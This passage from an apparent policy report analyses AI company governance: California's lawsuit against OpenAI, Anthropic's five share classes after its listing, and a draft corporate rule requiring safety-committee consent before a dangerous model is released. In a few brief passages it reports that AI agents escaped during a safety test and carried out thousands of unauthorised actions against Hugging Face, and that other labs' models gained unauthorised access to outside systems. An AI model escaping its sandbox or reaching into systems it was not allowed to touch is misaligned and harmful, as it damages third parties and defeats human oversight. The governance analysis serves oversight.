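Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reported that Bonta is seeking court orders that would require OpenAI to have monitoring systems and secure testing environments. He also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. It would be $400,000 if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both defendants, or about $85 million if each of the roughly 17,000 actions in the Hugging Face attack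 did. Either sum is small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the orders matter more than the penalties. Any money the Foundation paid would come out of the charitable assets that Bonta's office is supposed to protect.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. That may help OpenAI argue that the risk is hard to avoid, but it does not answer the charges that OpenAI misled the public or ignored its own warnings.

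The case is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on the allegations. In late November, The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Bonta had defended the suit in his newsletter.

### What enforcing a condition would involve

Bonta could win this case without the court deciding whether anyone can enforce the conditions on OpenAI's governance. To get a ruling on that, he would have to sue the Foundation under the memorandum, identify a promise it had broken, and ask for an order that a judge could supervise.

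Courts are well suited to enforcing some of the conditions. If OpenAI had left the second independent seat empty or never published its annual report on the mission, a judge could order it to comply by a set date without forming any view about AI. An official could also bring such a case before a model had hurt anyone, whereas Bonta filed his nuisance suit after an attack.

The safety conditions are harder to enforce. The California Attorney General's memorandum requires the company's certificate to contain the clause on considering only the mission, and it does. If directors secretly weighed profit, they would violate the certificate, but the Foundation might still have kept its promise to the state. The memorandum also guarantees the SSC's authority to halt a release but does not require the SSC to use it. To challenge a decision not to halt a release, Bonta would have to show that the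 Foundation's directors had neglected their duty to the charity, for instance by ignoring warnings. A judge would be reluctant to rule that a model was too dangerous when informed directors had concluded otherwise.

Bonta might do better with a claim that OpenAI withheld information. OpenAI promised to give his office timely information about its operations ahead of their regular meetings. If it held back what he says it did, it may have broken that promise as well as resisting his subpoenas. His agreement not to oppose the restructuring also depended on OpenAI having left out no material facts, and he reserved all his rights. In May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI cited evidence from Musk's lawsuit when it asked him to revisit the agreement, according to the Economic Security Project. If that evidence shows that OpenAI concealed something important in 2025, he could argue that he is free to object. Persuading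 a court to undo the restructuring would be much harder, since investors have put in billions of dollars in reliance on it.

Even a modest victory in court would make a condition harder for OpenAI to escape. A future attorney general could agree to end the memorandum, but if a judge had ordered OpenAI to comply with a condition, the two sides would have to ask the court to lift the order. Until then, violating the order could be contempt of court.

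## Anthropic's certificate as a listed company, late 2026

OpenAI's structure rests partly on conditions that two attorneys general can enforce. Anthropic has no charity above it, so the limits on the company have to come mainly from its own documents, which it rewrote in the autumn of 2026 to sell shares to the public. It priced the shares at $83 each on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026), and they began trading on Nasdaq the next day. On November 20 it announced that the offering had closed with the sale of 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026). At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026).

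Many of the new stockholders bought shares for the return and may care little about the mission. Anthropic had prepared for this over the summer. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported a plan to give the founders extra votes, which they had never had, to help insulate them from outside shareholder pressure. By September, Anthropic was asking its existing shareholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

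### Five classes of shares

Anthropic set out the result in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, and restated it on November 17 in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). There are five classes of common stock. In the table, the conditions for ending Class F come from Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a press account of the final prospectus, and the condition for ending Class E comes from thezvi.

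| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, employees and other investors | One per share | Full | No set end; it does not convert into another class |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board; no vote on general matters | None | It outlasts Class F, and has its own conditions for amendment |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are seven co-founders | 50.1% of all votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None | Anthropic takes it back for nothing some time after too few founders remain, or it can end if Founder LLC dissolves |
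| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None | It ends with Class F |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | The same as Class A | It generally becomes Class A when the holder sells to an unaffiliated buyer |

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, likened the design to how other founders and the New York Times have kept control. Founders with the usual ten-vote shares lose influence as they sell their stock or as the company issues more. Anthropic's founders don't, because Class F is a single share whose votes are recalculated for each ballot, always to about 1.004 times the Class A total. If Class A has 7.5 billion votes, the founders' share has about 7.53 billion, and if Anthropic then issues another billion Class A shares, that rises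 to about 8.53 billion.

The seven members of Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member. Each member has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority normally decides, so any four of them control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. Some decisions need more than a majority. If the members cannot agree, Libnanews reports, the share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, provided enough holders take part. For example, if one founder has left and the other six divide three against three, a 60% to 40% Class A vote for a proposal would split the Class F votes the same way, so the ordinary stockholders would decide the matter.

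Anthropic's largest commercial partners have no part in these votes through their Class N shares, which are non-voting. Amazon holds about 1.92 billion of these shares and Alphabet, Google's parent, holds about 1.79 billion, together two-thirds of the class. Anthropic sold about 313 million more to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC Partners in a private sale alongside the offering, according to NTV's *Anthropic'ten ilk halka arzda 1 milyar 127 milyon hisse satışı* (2026). Amazon has also capped its stake at 12%, according to documents filed with Anthropic's prospectus and cited in Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

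### A proposal that every public investor supports

Suppose a stockholder proposes a bylaw requiring a written safety review before Anthropic releases any model, and every investor outside the founding group votes for it. The seven founders also own Class A shares, which give each of them about 1.6% of the total vote after the offering, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, or about 11.2% together. The other Class A stockholders have 38.7% of the total vote.

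If all seven founders oppose the bylaw, it fails by 61.3% to 38.7%. If three of them support it, their own shares count in favor along with the public's, but the other four still direct all of Class F's votes, and the bylaw fails by 56.5% to 43.5%. These figures are approximate because the founders' reported holdings include some stock options and unvested shares. Anthropic warned prospective buyers that they could not change the outcome of a stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote."

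Unless the certificate requires a larger majority for bylaws, four founders could also adopt this bylaw even if every other stockholder, including the other three founders, voted against it. Anyone who wants to change Anthropic's bylaws by a stockholder vote therefore has to persuade four founders.

### The seven board seats

The Class T directors, whom the Trust elects rather than stockholders at large, must make up a majority of the board's authorised seats, which means four on a board of seven. The founders' share decides who fills the other three. The Trust has a right to four seats, not to a majority of the serving directors, so if the trustees leave one seat empty, as they did for long periods before the listing, their three directors can only tie with the other three.

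Anthropic writes that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, which allows for an exception, and thezvi calls one of the four seats "trickier" than the others. Some press coverage described the exception as a right of consent, meaning the Trust could fill the last seat only with a candidate the board's nominating committee accepted. If so, the trustees freely choose three directors, the founders choose three, and the committee can reject the trustees' choice for the seat that would give either side a majority.

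Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair, sits on the nominating committee. Stock exchanges normally require independent directors to choose board nominees, but Anthropic is exempt because it counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A controlled company is one in which a single holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. Such companies also don't need a mostly independent board or an independent pay committee, but they must still have an independent audit committee.

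UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reported that Anthropic attributes its controlled status to the Trust's power to elect most of the board, not to the founders' share of the vote. The trustees are supposed to be independent of management, but their control has let Anthropic put one of its top executives on the committee that helps choose directors. A company can decline the exemption that allows this, and Anthropic would have given up little by doing so.

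### Dismissing the chief executive

The trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they can elect directors who could. If all four of the Trust's directors concluded that he was about to release a dangerous model and proposed to dismiss him, they would win by four votes to three, provided the bylaws require only a simple majority. The founders' share does not count in this vote, because the board chooses the chief executive.

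The outcome is different if his sister, Daniela Amodei, holds one of the Trust's four seats. Under the earlier plan, the Trust was eventually to fill her seat, and Kingston thought in 2026 that it already had. If she votes against the dismissal, it fails by four to three. The trustees could remove her from the board and try again, but the remaining six directors might split evenly, and a tied motion fails, so the trustees would have to fill her seat first. She would no longer be on the nominating committee, but if the committee's consent were needed, its other members could still reject or delay the trustees' candidate.

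The founders could also make a dismissal harder in advance. Delaware law lets a bylaw require more than a simple majority of directors for a decision, and OpenAI Group already has such a bylaw, which protects its chief executive. Anthropic's founders could use Class F to adopt a bylaw requiring five of seven votes for dismissal, unless the certificate protects the Trust's directors against such changes. Such a bylaw would probably pass the test in *CA v. AFSCME* because it concerns how the board decides.

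If the dismissal succeeded, Amodei might still sit on the board. He would also keep his vote in Founder LLC as long as he remained what Libnanews calls an "eligible" founder. If eligibility depends on working at Anthropic, the board's power to dismiss executives also gives it some influence over Class F. After the first dismissal, six founders would direct the share, and they could deadlock.

It is harder to say whether the decision would last longer than OpenAI's did in 2023. OpenAI's employees had no vote, but they forced the directors to back down by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and they can also vote with the founders against the Trust.

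### How founders and employees can overrule the Trust

According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees vote with them. The employees vote through Class E stock, which carries no economic rights. An employee's number of votes depends almost entirely on how many Anthropic shares they have pledged to charity.

This replaced the earlier thresholds, which depended partly on the votes of preferred investors. Those thresholds would have been hard to keep, because preferred stock usually converts into common stock when a company goes public. In 2024, critics worried that Amazon and Google might be able to strip the Trust of its powers. Both now hold non-voting shares, and the founders need the support of employees.

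The protection employees offer depends on how many of their votes the founders need and who holds those votes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's staff have pledged 100 million shares and that thirty early employees account for 60 million of them. If a simple majority of Class E were enough, those thirty could agree to overrule the Trust even if thousands of others objected. If 75% were required, the others could block it. Libnanews mentions that the Class T terms have their own amendment conditions but does not give the percentages.

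Counting pledged shares has a sensible purpose, since an employee who has promised stock to charity gains less personally from a higher share price than one who plans to keep it. But pledged shares also give people a charitable reason to want the price to rise, because a higher price means more money for causes they care about. Someone who expects to fund malaria treatment with Anthropic stock could sincerely oppose a long delay to a profitable model.

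The trustees could use Class T's separate vote to block an ordinary amendment that removed the Trust's power over the board. For the override to work without their agreement, the certificate must already contain a term under which Class T loses its rights or passes to someone else once the override receives the required votes. If that term covers the whole process, the founders and employees would not need any of the Trust's directors to agree.

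According to KSL's account of the prospectus, Anthropic has planned for the possibility that Class T ends or that someone not bound by the mission obtains it, and says these provisions "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change." Directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose, but those would leave them wide discretion, as at any PBC, and nobody outside the company would choose most of the directors.

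The public benefit purpose has less protection against the founders and the board acting together. Unless the certificate requires more, Class F alone has the stockholder majority needed to change it. The trustees' best defence would be the four directors they elect, since Class T has no vote on general matters.

### When the founders leave

The founders' control has no fixed end date. It lasts until there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. Anthropic then takes back the Class F share 450 days later, without paying for it. For instance, if five of the seven founders had left by January 1, 2035, and none returned, the share would disappear around late June 2036.

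Until that process starts, control becomes more concentrated as founders leave. If only three members remained, two would form a majority and could direct 50.1% of the votes at a company worth more than a trillion dollars. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasted Anthropic's group of seven with SpaceX, where Elon Musk holds the power alone. That contrast is fair today, but departures may make it less so over the next twenty years.

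Once Class F is gone, Class E goes too, and employees lose their part in overruling the Trust. Class T remains, and the trustees would still elect most of the board. Class A stockholders would elect the rest and decide general matters. According to thezvi, the Trust would then run Anthropic, although it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. This slightly overstates the Trust's power, because the trustees would still act only through directors. But they would no longer share power with a founding group, and their judgment about dangerous models would matter far more than it does now.

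At that point the board also divides into three groups of similar size serving three-year terms, so only one group is up for election each year. Most large American companies have abandoned this arrangement because it makes directors slower to answer to stockholders. Anthropic wants it as a defence against takeovers. While the Trust elects four directors, the defence adds little, because a hostile buyer could win at most three seats however often elections took place. It would matter if Class T had ended, because a buyer would then have to win two annual elections to gain a majority of the seven seats, which would be split into groups of two, two and three. By default, the buyer also could not remove the remaining directors early without cause.

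### The safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the filing were Vas Narasimhan of Novartis and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Because both are directors, the board could give the committee real authority under Delaware law, including the power to stop a release.

Neither man has a background in AI research. Narasimhan has useful experience running a drug company, which must prove its products safe before selling them. But a regulator sets the standards for drug tests, while Anthropic largely sets its own. The committee will need staff or outside experts who can tell it when a reassuring test result means little. With only two members, it can also deadlock. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by comparison, has an AI researcher as its chair and an acknowledged power to halt a release.

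The directors also have more of a financial stake in Anthropic than the trustees do. Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, has 9,410 shares from his pay as a director, worth about $780,000 at the offering price. A charitable fund he established expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more. An independent trustee can therefore end up choosing a director who gains when the share price rises, though these sums probably matter little to someone as rich as Hastings.

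### How well this protects the mission from investors

Anthropic argued in its prospectus that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." Its argument for the structure is strongest on takeovers. The profit-seeking bidder in Hart and Zingales's theory of amoral drift could buy every Class A share on the market and still hold less than half the votes, so the founders don't have to run the company as that bidder would to prevent a takeover. Anthropic acknowledged that the structure could also block mergers and tender offers that other stockholders would welcome.

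The prospectus also gives cautious directors some legal cover. Anthropic warned buyers that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their "short, medium or long-term financial interests," and that it might delay or abandon business opportunities for the sake of its public benefit purpose. An investor who loses money when the company holds back a model will find it hard to claim that the risk was not disclosed, though the warning does not commit Anthropic to holding one back.

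The protection is weaker against investors who are also suppliers, because votes were never their main source of influence. Anthropic has promised to spend $111 billion on cloud computing from Google, $110 billion from Amazon and $31 billion from Microsoft, whether or not it uses what it pays for, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes. Its cloud agreements come to around $450 billion over seven to ten years. Google can also make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, Rijo found. If a safety delay caused Anthropic to miss a target, it could lose funding just when it was earning less, without Google having to vote on anything.

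Anthropic could probably afford to wait for a while. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the offering and the private sale raised roughly another $118 billion before fees. Together, these would cover four to five and a half years of cloud payments if the payments were spread evenly, but not the company's other costs as well. A pause of a few months would be expensive, but the company would survive it. The pressure to avoid a pause would come more from competition and the fall in the share price than from a shortage of cash.

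### The objection that it entrenches the founders

Insulating a company's leaders from investors protects its mission only as far as those leaders want to pursue it. The founders each own about 1.3% of the company, or about 9% together, and have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they did so and kept no votes over the donated shares, they would own under 2% of the company's value and still direct just over half of the general votes. (Dario Amodei has, however, kept the votes on about 4.6 million shares that now belong to charitable funds.) Supporters can reasonably see the pledges as evidence that the founders are not in it for the money. But as the founders gave away their shares, they would also lose less money if they managed the company badly.

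Their record gives some reason for doubt. Anthropic dropped its broad commitment to pause in February 2026, nine months before the public could buy a share, so stock-market investors cannot have forced the change. Around the time of the listing, the Center for AI Safety published a statement called "MisAnthropic," accusing the company of calling for an industry slowdown while quietly removing its own safety limits and racing for market dominance. About ninety people signed it, according to Monitor.hr's *Čeka se da Claude sam sebi postane šef*, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, some advocates of faster AI development, and Oliver Hart himself.

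Some of the signatories compete with Anthropic, and the company had explained its policy change at length, so "quietly" is an unfair description of it. The accusation is still relevant to the design. Thezvi concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from admitting outside evaluators, and that its central business plan was to have AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Class F protects that plan from both impatient and cautious investors.

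The listing made it easier for outsiders to buy a large enough stake to sue over the PBC balancing duty. The minimum fell from about $19 billion (2% of the company at its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion) to $2 million (about 24,100 shares at the offering price). An organisation that cares about safety could raise that sum from donors, but it would still have to overcome the law's deference to directors' balancing decisions. Federal securities law also lets investors sue over false statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic has more to lose than before if it misdescribes its safeguards.

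### No share class votes on releases

None of the five classes of stock carries an express right to approve or refuse the release of a model. The founders vote on stockholder matters, the employees on a few special questions, and the trustees on directors. The trustees can veto certain Risk Reports under the company's safety policy, not through Class T.

If the trustees feared a particular release, they would still have to persuade or replace their directors, and they might not do so in time. All four directors might have to agree to stop the release.

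When Anthropic rewrote its whole certificate in 2026, it entrenched the founders' control over votes but not anyone's control over model releases. There is a reasonable argument for leaving releases to the board, which can weigh the evidence on each model. Trustees who meet part-time might block a harmless product or, worse, lend their authority to a dangerous one by approving it.

Anthropic could still add a new veto for Class T fairly easily. If the certificate sets no higher threshold, the change would need the votes of Class F and a resolution of the board, where most seats belong to the Trust. Four founders and four directors could adopt it even if every public investor objected.

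## Writing a release rule that binds, as the law stands in December 2026

Neither Anthropic's share classes nor the published terms of OpenAI's certificate require a safety body's consent before the company releases a dangerous model. The founders of a new Delaware developer could still write such a rule. The version below is an illustration, not legal advice.

> 1. The company may not release a dangerous model without the safety committee's written consent.
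> 2. A model is dangerous if it reaches a threshold on the company's published list, or if the independent evaluator cannot rule out that it does. The company may add thresholds freely, but may relax or remove one only with the committee's consent.
> 3. The company releases a model when it gives any outsider access to the model or its weights, or when it uses the model internally for anything except tests in an environment the committee has approved.
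> 4. The committee may see any record about the model and may question any employee in private.
> 5. The committee has five seats. Consent requires three votes, which the members record in a signed document within 30 days of receiving a complete file. Otherwise the committee has refused.
> 6. The rule binds every business the company controls. Nobody may change or escape it, whether by amendment, merger, sale or a move to another state, without the committee's consent or two stockholder votes of at least 85%, held a year apart.

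### Five places to put the rule

| Place | Is it valid? | Who could repeal it? | Who could enforce it? | How might management avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal policy | Yes | The board, or the executives who adopted it | The board | Rewrite it before the release |
| Bylaw | Doubtful as drafted; safer as a voting rule for the board | Stockholders, and usually the board | Stockholders | Ask the board to repeal it, or to put allies on the committee |
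| Certificate of incorporation | Very probably | The board and the stockholders, by the vote the rule requires | Stockholders, and perhaps Delaware's attorney general | Deny that the model is dangerous |
| Special share with a veto | Very probably | The board and the stockholders, with the holder's consent | The holder | Win over the holder, or whoever appoints its leaders |
| Contract | Yes with a stockholder; less certain with anyone else | Both parties together | The other party | Get the other party to waive it, or break it and pay damages |

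If a company designates a policy as its framework under California's SB 53, the state can penalise a breach, which gives the policy some force. The company can still relax the policy before doing something that would breach it.

If written as a bylaw, the rule conflicts with *CA v. AFSCME* because it dictates a decision and makes no exception for the directors' fiduciary duties. Two other bylaws would come close to the same result. The founders could assign release decisions to a safety committee of directors, or they could use section 141(b) of the Delaware General Corporation Law to require more than a simple majority of the board to approve a release. If releasing a dangerous model required a unanimous vote, any one director could block it.

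The board could weaken the committee without repealing the bylaw. It may name alternates to replace absent or disqualified members, and unless the company's documents forbid it, the committee may hand its authority to a subcommittee of one member. The founders should rule out subcommittees and restrict who can serve as an alternate.

The certificate is a much safer place for a release rule than the bylaws, because it can move decisions away from the board. If it gives them to outsiders, those outsiders take on the directors' duties, which in a public benefit corporation include weighing stockholders' financial interests. The founders could exclude those interests from consideration with a mission-only clause like OpenAI's.

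They could also phrase the rule as a limit on the company's powers. Under section 124 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a release that exceeded those powers would not be invalid for that reason, so customers could normally rely on their contracts. But a stockholder could ask a court to stop the release, and the company could recover its losses from the officers or directors responsible. Delaware's attorney general could also sue to stop the company from carrying on unauthorised business, which would give a public official a role at a developer that no charity controls. A court might, however, treat the rule as an internal procedure rather than a limit on power, so the certificate should state expressly that the company has no power to make a release that breaks the rule.

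A stockholder with a single share could probably enforce the rule. The 2% ownership minimum for lawsuits against public benefit corporations applies to suits over the duty to balance interests, and a flat prohibition doesn't require any balancing.

The founders could instead attach the veto to a special share and give that share to a purpose trust or a non-profit. If the certificate already authorises the board to issue new stock on terms it chooses, section 151(a) of the Delaware Code lets the board create the share without another stockholder vote. The holder can sue over its own rights without having to show that the company suffered a loss. Unless they control the company, stockholders may generally vote as they see fit, so the holder would not have to weigh investors' profits against safety as a board would. The holder could agree in advance to follow the safety committee's decisions,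 or could serve as the safety body itself.

### The *Moelis* litigation

The law on contracts that restrict a board changed because of a dispute at Moelis & Company, an investment bank. In 2014, one day before its shares began trading publicly, the bank signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis, and three of his affiliates. The agreement required the board to get his approval in advance for eighteen categories of action, according to Morris James' *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* (2024), a law firm's summary. It also let him choose most of the directors even with less than a majority of the votes, and it guaranteed his nominees a proportionate share of the seats on every committee.

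Almost nine years later, a pension fund that owned stock in the bank sued, arguing that these terms violated section 141(a) by taking decisions away from the board. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery mostly agreed. In *Opinion Addressing the Validity of Provisions in a Stockholder Agreement*, Laster described the case as a conflict between market practice and the statute, and held that the statute had to prevail.

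As Potter Anderson's *W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* explains, Laster first distinguished internal governance arrangements, which must comply with section 141(a), from external commercial agreements, which do not have to. He treated the founder's agreement as internal governance and struck down the terms that interfered most with the board. He objected to where the company had put those terms. Goodwin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates Governance Rights in Stockholder Agreement* (2024) noted that most or all of them would have been valid in the certificate of incorporation.

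Investors had relied on such agreements for years, and Neff, Gerber and colleagues estimate in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling* that the decision cast doubt on thousands of them. The legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18) to the corporation law, effective August 1, 2024. The section also covers older agreements, but not lawsuits already pending on that date, so the *Moelis* appeal continued under the old law.

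On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling. Justice Traynor wrote for a unanimous court that the bank could lawfully have put the founder's rights in its certificate. The rights were therefore at most "voidable," meaning a court could cancel them if somebody objected in time, and the fund had sued long after the three-year limit. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) points out that the court did not decide whether the agreement had been valid.

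Traynor's reasoning helps founders who want their release rule in the certificate. The pension fund could not name any mandatory rule of Delaware law that would have barred eighteen consent rights from the certificate, and a single consent right over dangerous models should be no harder to defend.

The decision also means that opponents of a contract cannot normally wait a decade and then argue that its terms were improper from the start. But Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* (2026) emphasises that the court left room for later challenges to how a term works in particular circumstances. A stockholder might bring such a challenge the first time the safety committee blocked a profitable model.

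### What a contract can restrict without amending the certificate

Section 122(18) allows a company to promise a current or prospective stockholder that it will not take a specified action, or will take it only with the consent of named "persons or bodies." Those who give consent do not have to be stockholders or directors. A contract could therefore give a panel of outside scientists a veto, which a bylaw could not do.

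Suppose a safety non-profit buys one share in the developer and promises to keep it for ten years. In return, the company promises not to release a dangerous model without the panel's consent. The board sets the minimum the company must receive in exchange, and a stockholder's promise to act or refrain from acting can be enough. The agreement doesn't need a stockholder vote.

The contract cannot contradict the certificate or include a term that Delaware law would forbid in a certificate. Under section 122(18), a company cannot escape the contract merely because its certificate or the statute empowers the board to approve releases. But the section does not mention fiduciary duties, so a stockholder could still claim that the directors breached theirs by signing. The directors should therefore record why they thought the promise was good for the company.

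The non-profit's biggest problem would be getting a useful remedy. Because it would own only one share, it would lose almost no money if the company broke its promise, and a court might award it only a few dollars in damages. The contract should therefore provide that money is not an adequate remedy and that a court may order the company to withhold the model. The contract should also remain in force after a merger that turns the non-profit's share into cash.

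Section 122(18) does not cover a contract with someone who owns no stock. A genuine commercial contract probably does not need its protection, because section 141(a) does not restrict external commercial agreements. For example, an insurer could refuse to insure a developer that releases models without the panel's approval. A contract that only gives an outsider a veto over the board looks more like internal governance, and a court might strike it down. The outsider can largely avoid that risk by buying a share first.

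### What counts as dangerous

A definition based on computing power, like the one in SB 53, is easy to apply, but it measures danger poorly because a developer may build an equally capable model with less computing. A definition based on what the model can do is closer to the concern but harder to test, as Anthropic found with biological weapons. The founders could use computing power to decide which models the evaluator must test, and capability to decide which of those need consent.

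The treatment of uncertain results matters more than the exact threshold. Suppose the list counts a model as dangerous if it completes at least 50% of a set of difficult cyberattacks, and the evaluator measures 42% with a margin of error of ten points. The true figure could be as high as 52%, so the model needs consent. If the company pays for a larger test that again finds 42% but cuts the margin to five points, the highest plausible figure falls to 47% and the company may release the model without consent. This gives the company a reason to improve the test. If the rule instead treated uncertain results as safe, the company would gain from keeping the test imprecise.

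The rule should also require the evaluator to test the final version of the model, with the tools that customers will have and without filters that a thief could remove. A model can look harmless just because the testers lacked those tools, left the filters on, or had only two days.

Company staff know the model best but work for the people who want to release it. Section 142(b) of Delaware's corporation law can partly solve this problem, because it lets the bylaws prescribe how the company chooses its officers and how long they serve. A bylaw could let the safety committee appoint and dismiss the head of testing. If the company uses an outside evaluator instead, the committee should choose the firm and approve its fee, because an evaluator who hopes the chief executive will renew its contract is less independent.

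### Information, appointment and removal

A committee that depends on management for information can refuse only what management tells it about. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee receives the same information as the company's directors. That is a useful minimum, but it doesn't help if managers also keep a warning from the board. The draft therefore lets the committee question staff directly. The founders could also require the head of testing to report serious problems without being asked.

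Management's best chance to weaken a committee quietly is through appointments. If the members are directors, the holder of a special share can elect and remove them, but if they are outsiders, the rule has to specify who appoints them. A purpose trust could appoint them for single six-year terms, with removal only if a court finds misconduct. Members who cannot serve again have less reason to please whoever appointed them. The company should pay them a fixed sum in cash, because stock would give them a stake in each release they judge.

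Directors who are independent of the company often know less about its models. The certificate or bylaws may set qualifications for directors, so the founders could require at least two members to have recent experience in testing advanced AI systems. This would leave far fewer candidates, many of whom would have worked for a competitor.

### Deadlines and deadlock

The words "written consent" can cause trouble because section 141(f) lets a committee of directors act without a meeting only if every member agrees in writing or electronically. If the rule did not specify a majority, opponents could argue that four signatures out of five were not enough. The draft avoids this by requiring three votes at any time and treating the signed document as a record of those votes.

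Counting all five seats also protects against vacancies. By default, a committee's quorum is a majority of the members then serving, and a majority of those present decides. If three seats on a committee of directors were empty, the remaining two could approve a release. The draft prevents this, so a company that wanted to release a model would have to let the trust fill at least one seat.

If the committee doesn't answer within 30 days, the draft treats its silence as refusal, and the 30 days begin only when the file is complete. (California's agreement with OpenAI treats notices in a similar way.) If silence counted as consent, management could send the committee thousands of pages just before a holiday and wait. But treating silence as refusal lets a lazy or hostile committee block a release by never answering. The founders could let the company ask the Court of Chancery to order a decision,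 but not to order a release, because a judge has no good way to assess the model.

A vote can still be tied if one member is absent or has a conflict of interest. The certificate could break ties by giving one director an additional vote, which by default would also count in committees, but that director's appointment would then be the most contested. Treating a tie as a refusal is simpler and fits the purpose of a rule that requires positive consent.

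### Emergencies and internal use

Delay is sometimes more dangerous than release. For example, if attackers are exploiting a flaw in hospital software, a model that is too risky for general release may help defenders find and fix it. For such emergencies, the founders could let any two committee members approve access for named users for up to 14 days, after which access ends unless three members agree to extend it. Managers should not be able to declare the emergency themselves. This exception should never cover publishing a model's weights, since a company cannot recall downloaded copies.

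A rule limited to public releases would have missed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. A rule that covered internal use might also have missed it if it exempted all safety tests, because the agents escaped during one. The draft therefore exempts only tests run in an environment that the committee has approved.

This part of the rule would disrupt the company's daily work the most. Its researchers may use unreleased models for hours every day and produce new versions every week. If each version needed a separate 30-day review, the company would either stop this work or start ignoring the rule. The committee could instead approve a type of internal use for six months, with limits on what the model may access, and require a new request when a version crosses another threshold.

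### Amendments, mergers and moves

The vote required to amend the rule needs to reflect how votes are divided among the company's stockholders. Anthropic's seven founders together cast about 61% of the general votes, so they could repeal a rule that required only a simple majority to amend. If the threshold were 85%, they would also need about three-fifths of the other votes. But a high threshold gives little protection when nearly all the stockholders would profit from the release, which is the situation the rule is meant for. Requiring the consent of someone without a financial interest is a better safeguard.

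An absolute veto over amendments creates a different danger, because a committee that became corrupt or incompetent could block every attempt to correct it. The draft lets stockholders override the committee by voting twice, a year apart. They could remove a bad rule this way, but the year's wait would stop them from using the override to push through a model awaiting release.

A company can also get around a rule without amending it. It might merge into another company that has no such rule, license the model to an affiliate, or sell the weights to a buyer who releases them. Under section 266 of Delaware's corporation law, it can also convert to a corporation of another state if its board and a majority of its voting stock approve, unless its certificate requires more. The new state's law would then apply to its internal affairs. A special share's right to vote on amendments does not necessarily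 cover these transactions, so the founders should name each one in the certificate, as OpenAI's does for mergers and asset sales.

They could also put the rule in both the certificate and a contract with a non-profit stockholder. The contract would generally still bind the company after a move to another state, and the certificate would bind it even if the non-profit lost interest. Management would need the cooperation of people who have little in common to remove both.

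### Two proposals for reform

A voluntary rule depends on founders who want it. Fan and Nguyen propose to remove that dependence by amending corporate law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI start-up. Investors in these companies typically demand board seats and influence over hiring, budgets and a possible sale, which pushes an ordinary board to favour growth. Fan and Nguyen think OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI responded to real safety concerns with structures that created new conflicts. A legal requirement would address those concerns directly, without each start-up having to invent its own structure.

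If a statute required the committee, a company could not abolish it at will, and competitors would have to form one too. But under ordinary rules, investors could still elect and remove the directors who sit on it, and a committee that only advises could not stop a release. The proposal would therefore need rules on appointment, information and consent much like those in the draft. If only Delaware adopted it, companies could also avoid the requirement by incorporating elsewhere.

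Weiss is more sceptical of special structures and recommends a way for officials to judge them rather than a standard design. He asks whether a structure changes what the company decides, and whether it does so without driving away the money and talent that responsible development needs. He doubts that the best-known designs pass either test. Outsiders with formal control may give way to whoever supplies the company's funds, computing power or expertise, because they may think the company's collapse would be worse for the public than a compromise. They may also misjudge the danger. They can correct for an insider's greed, but they usually know less than the insider about the product.

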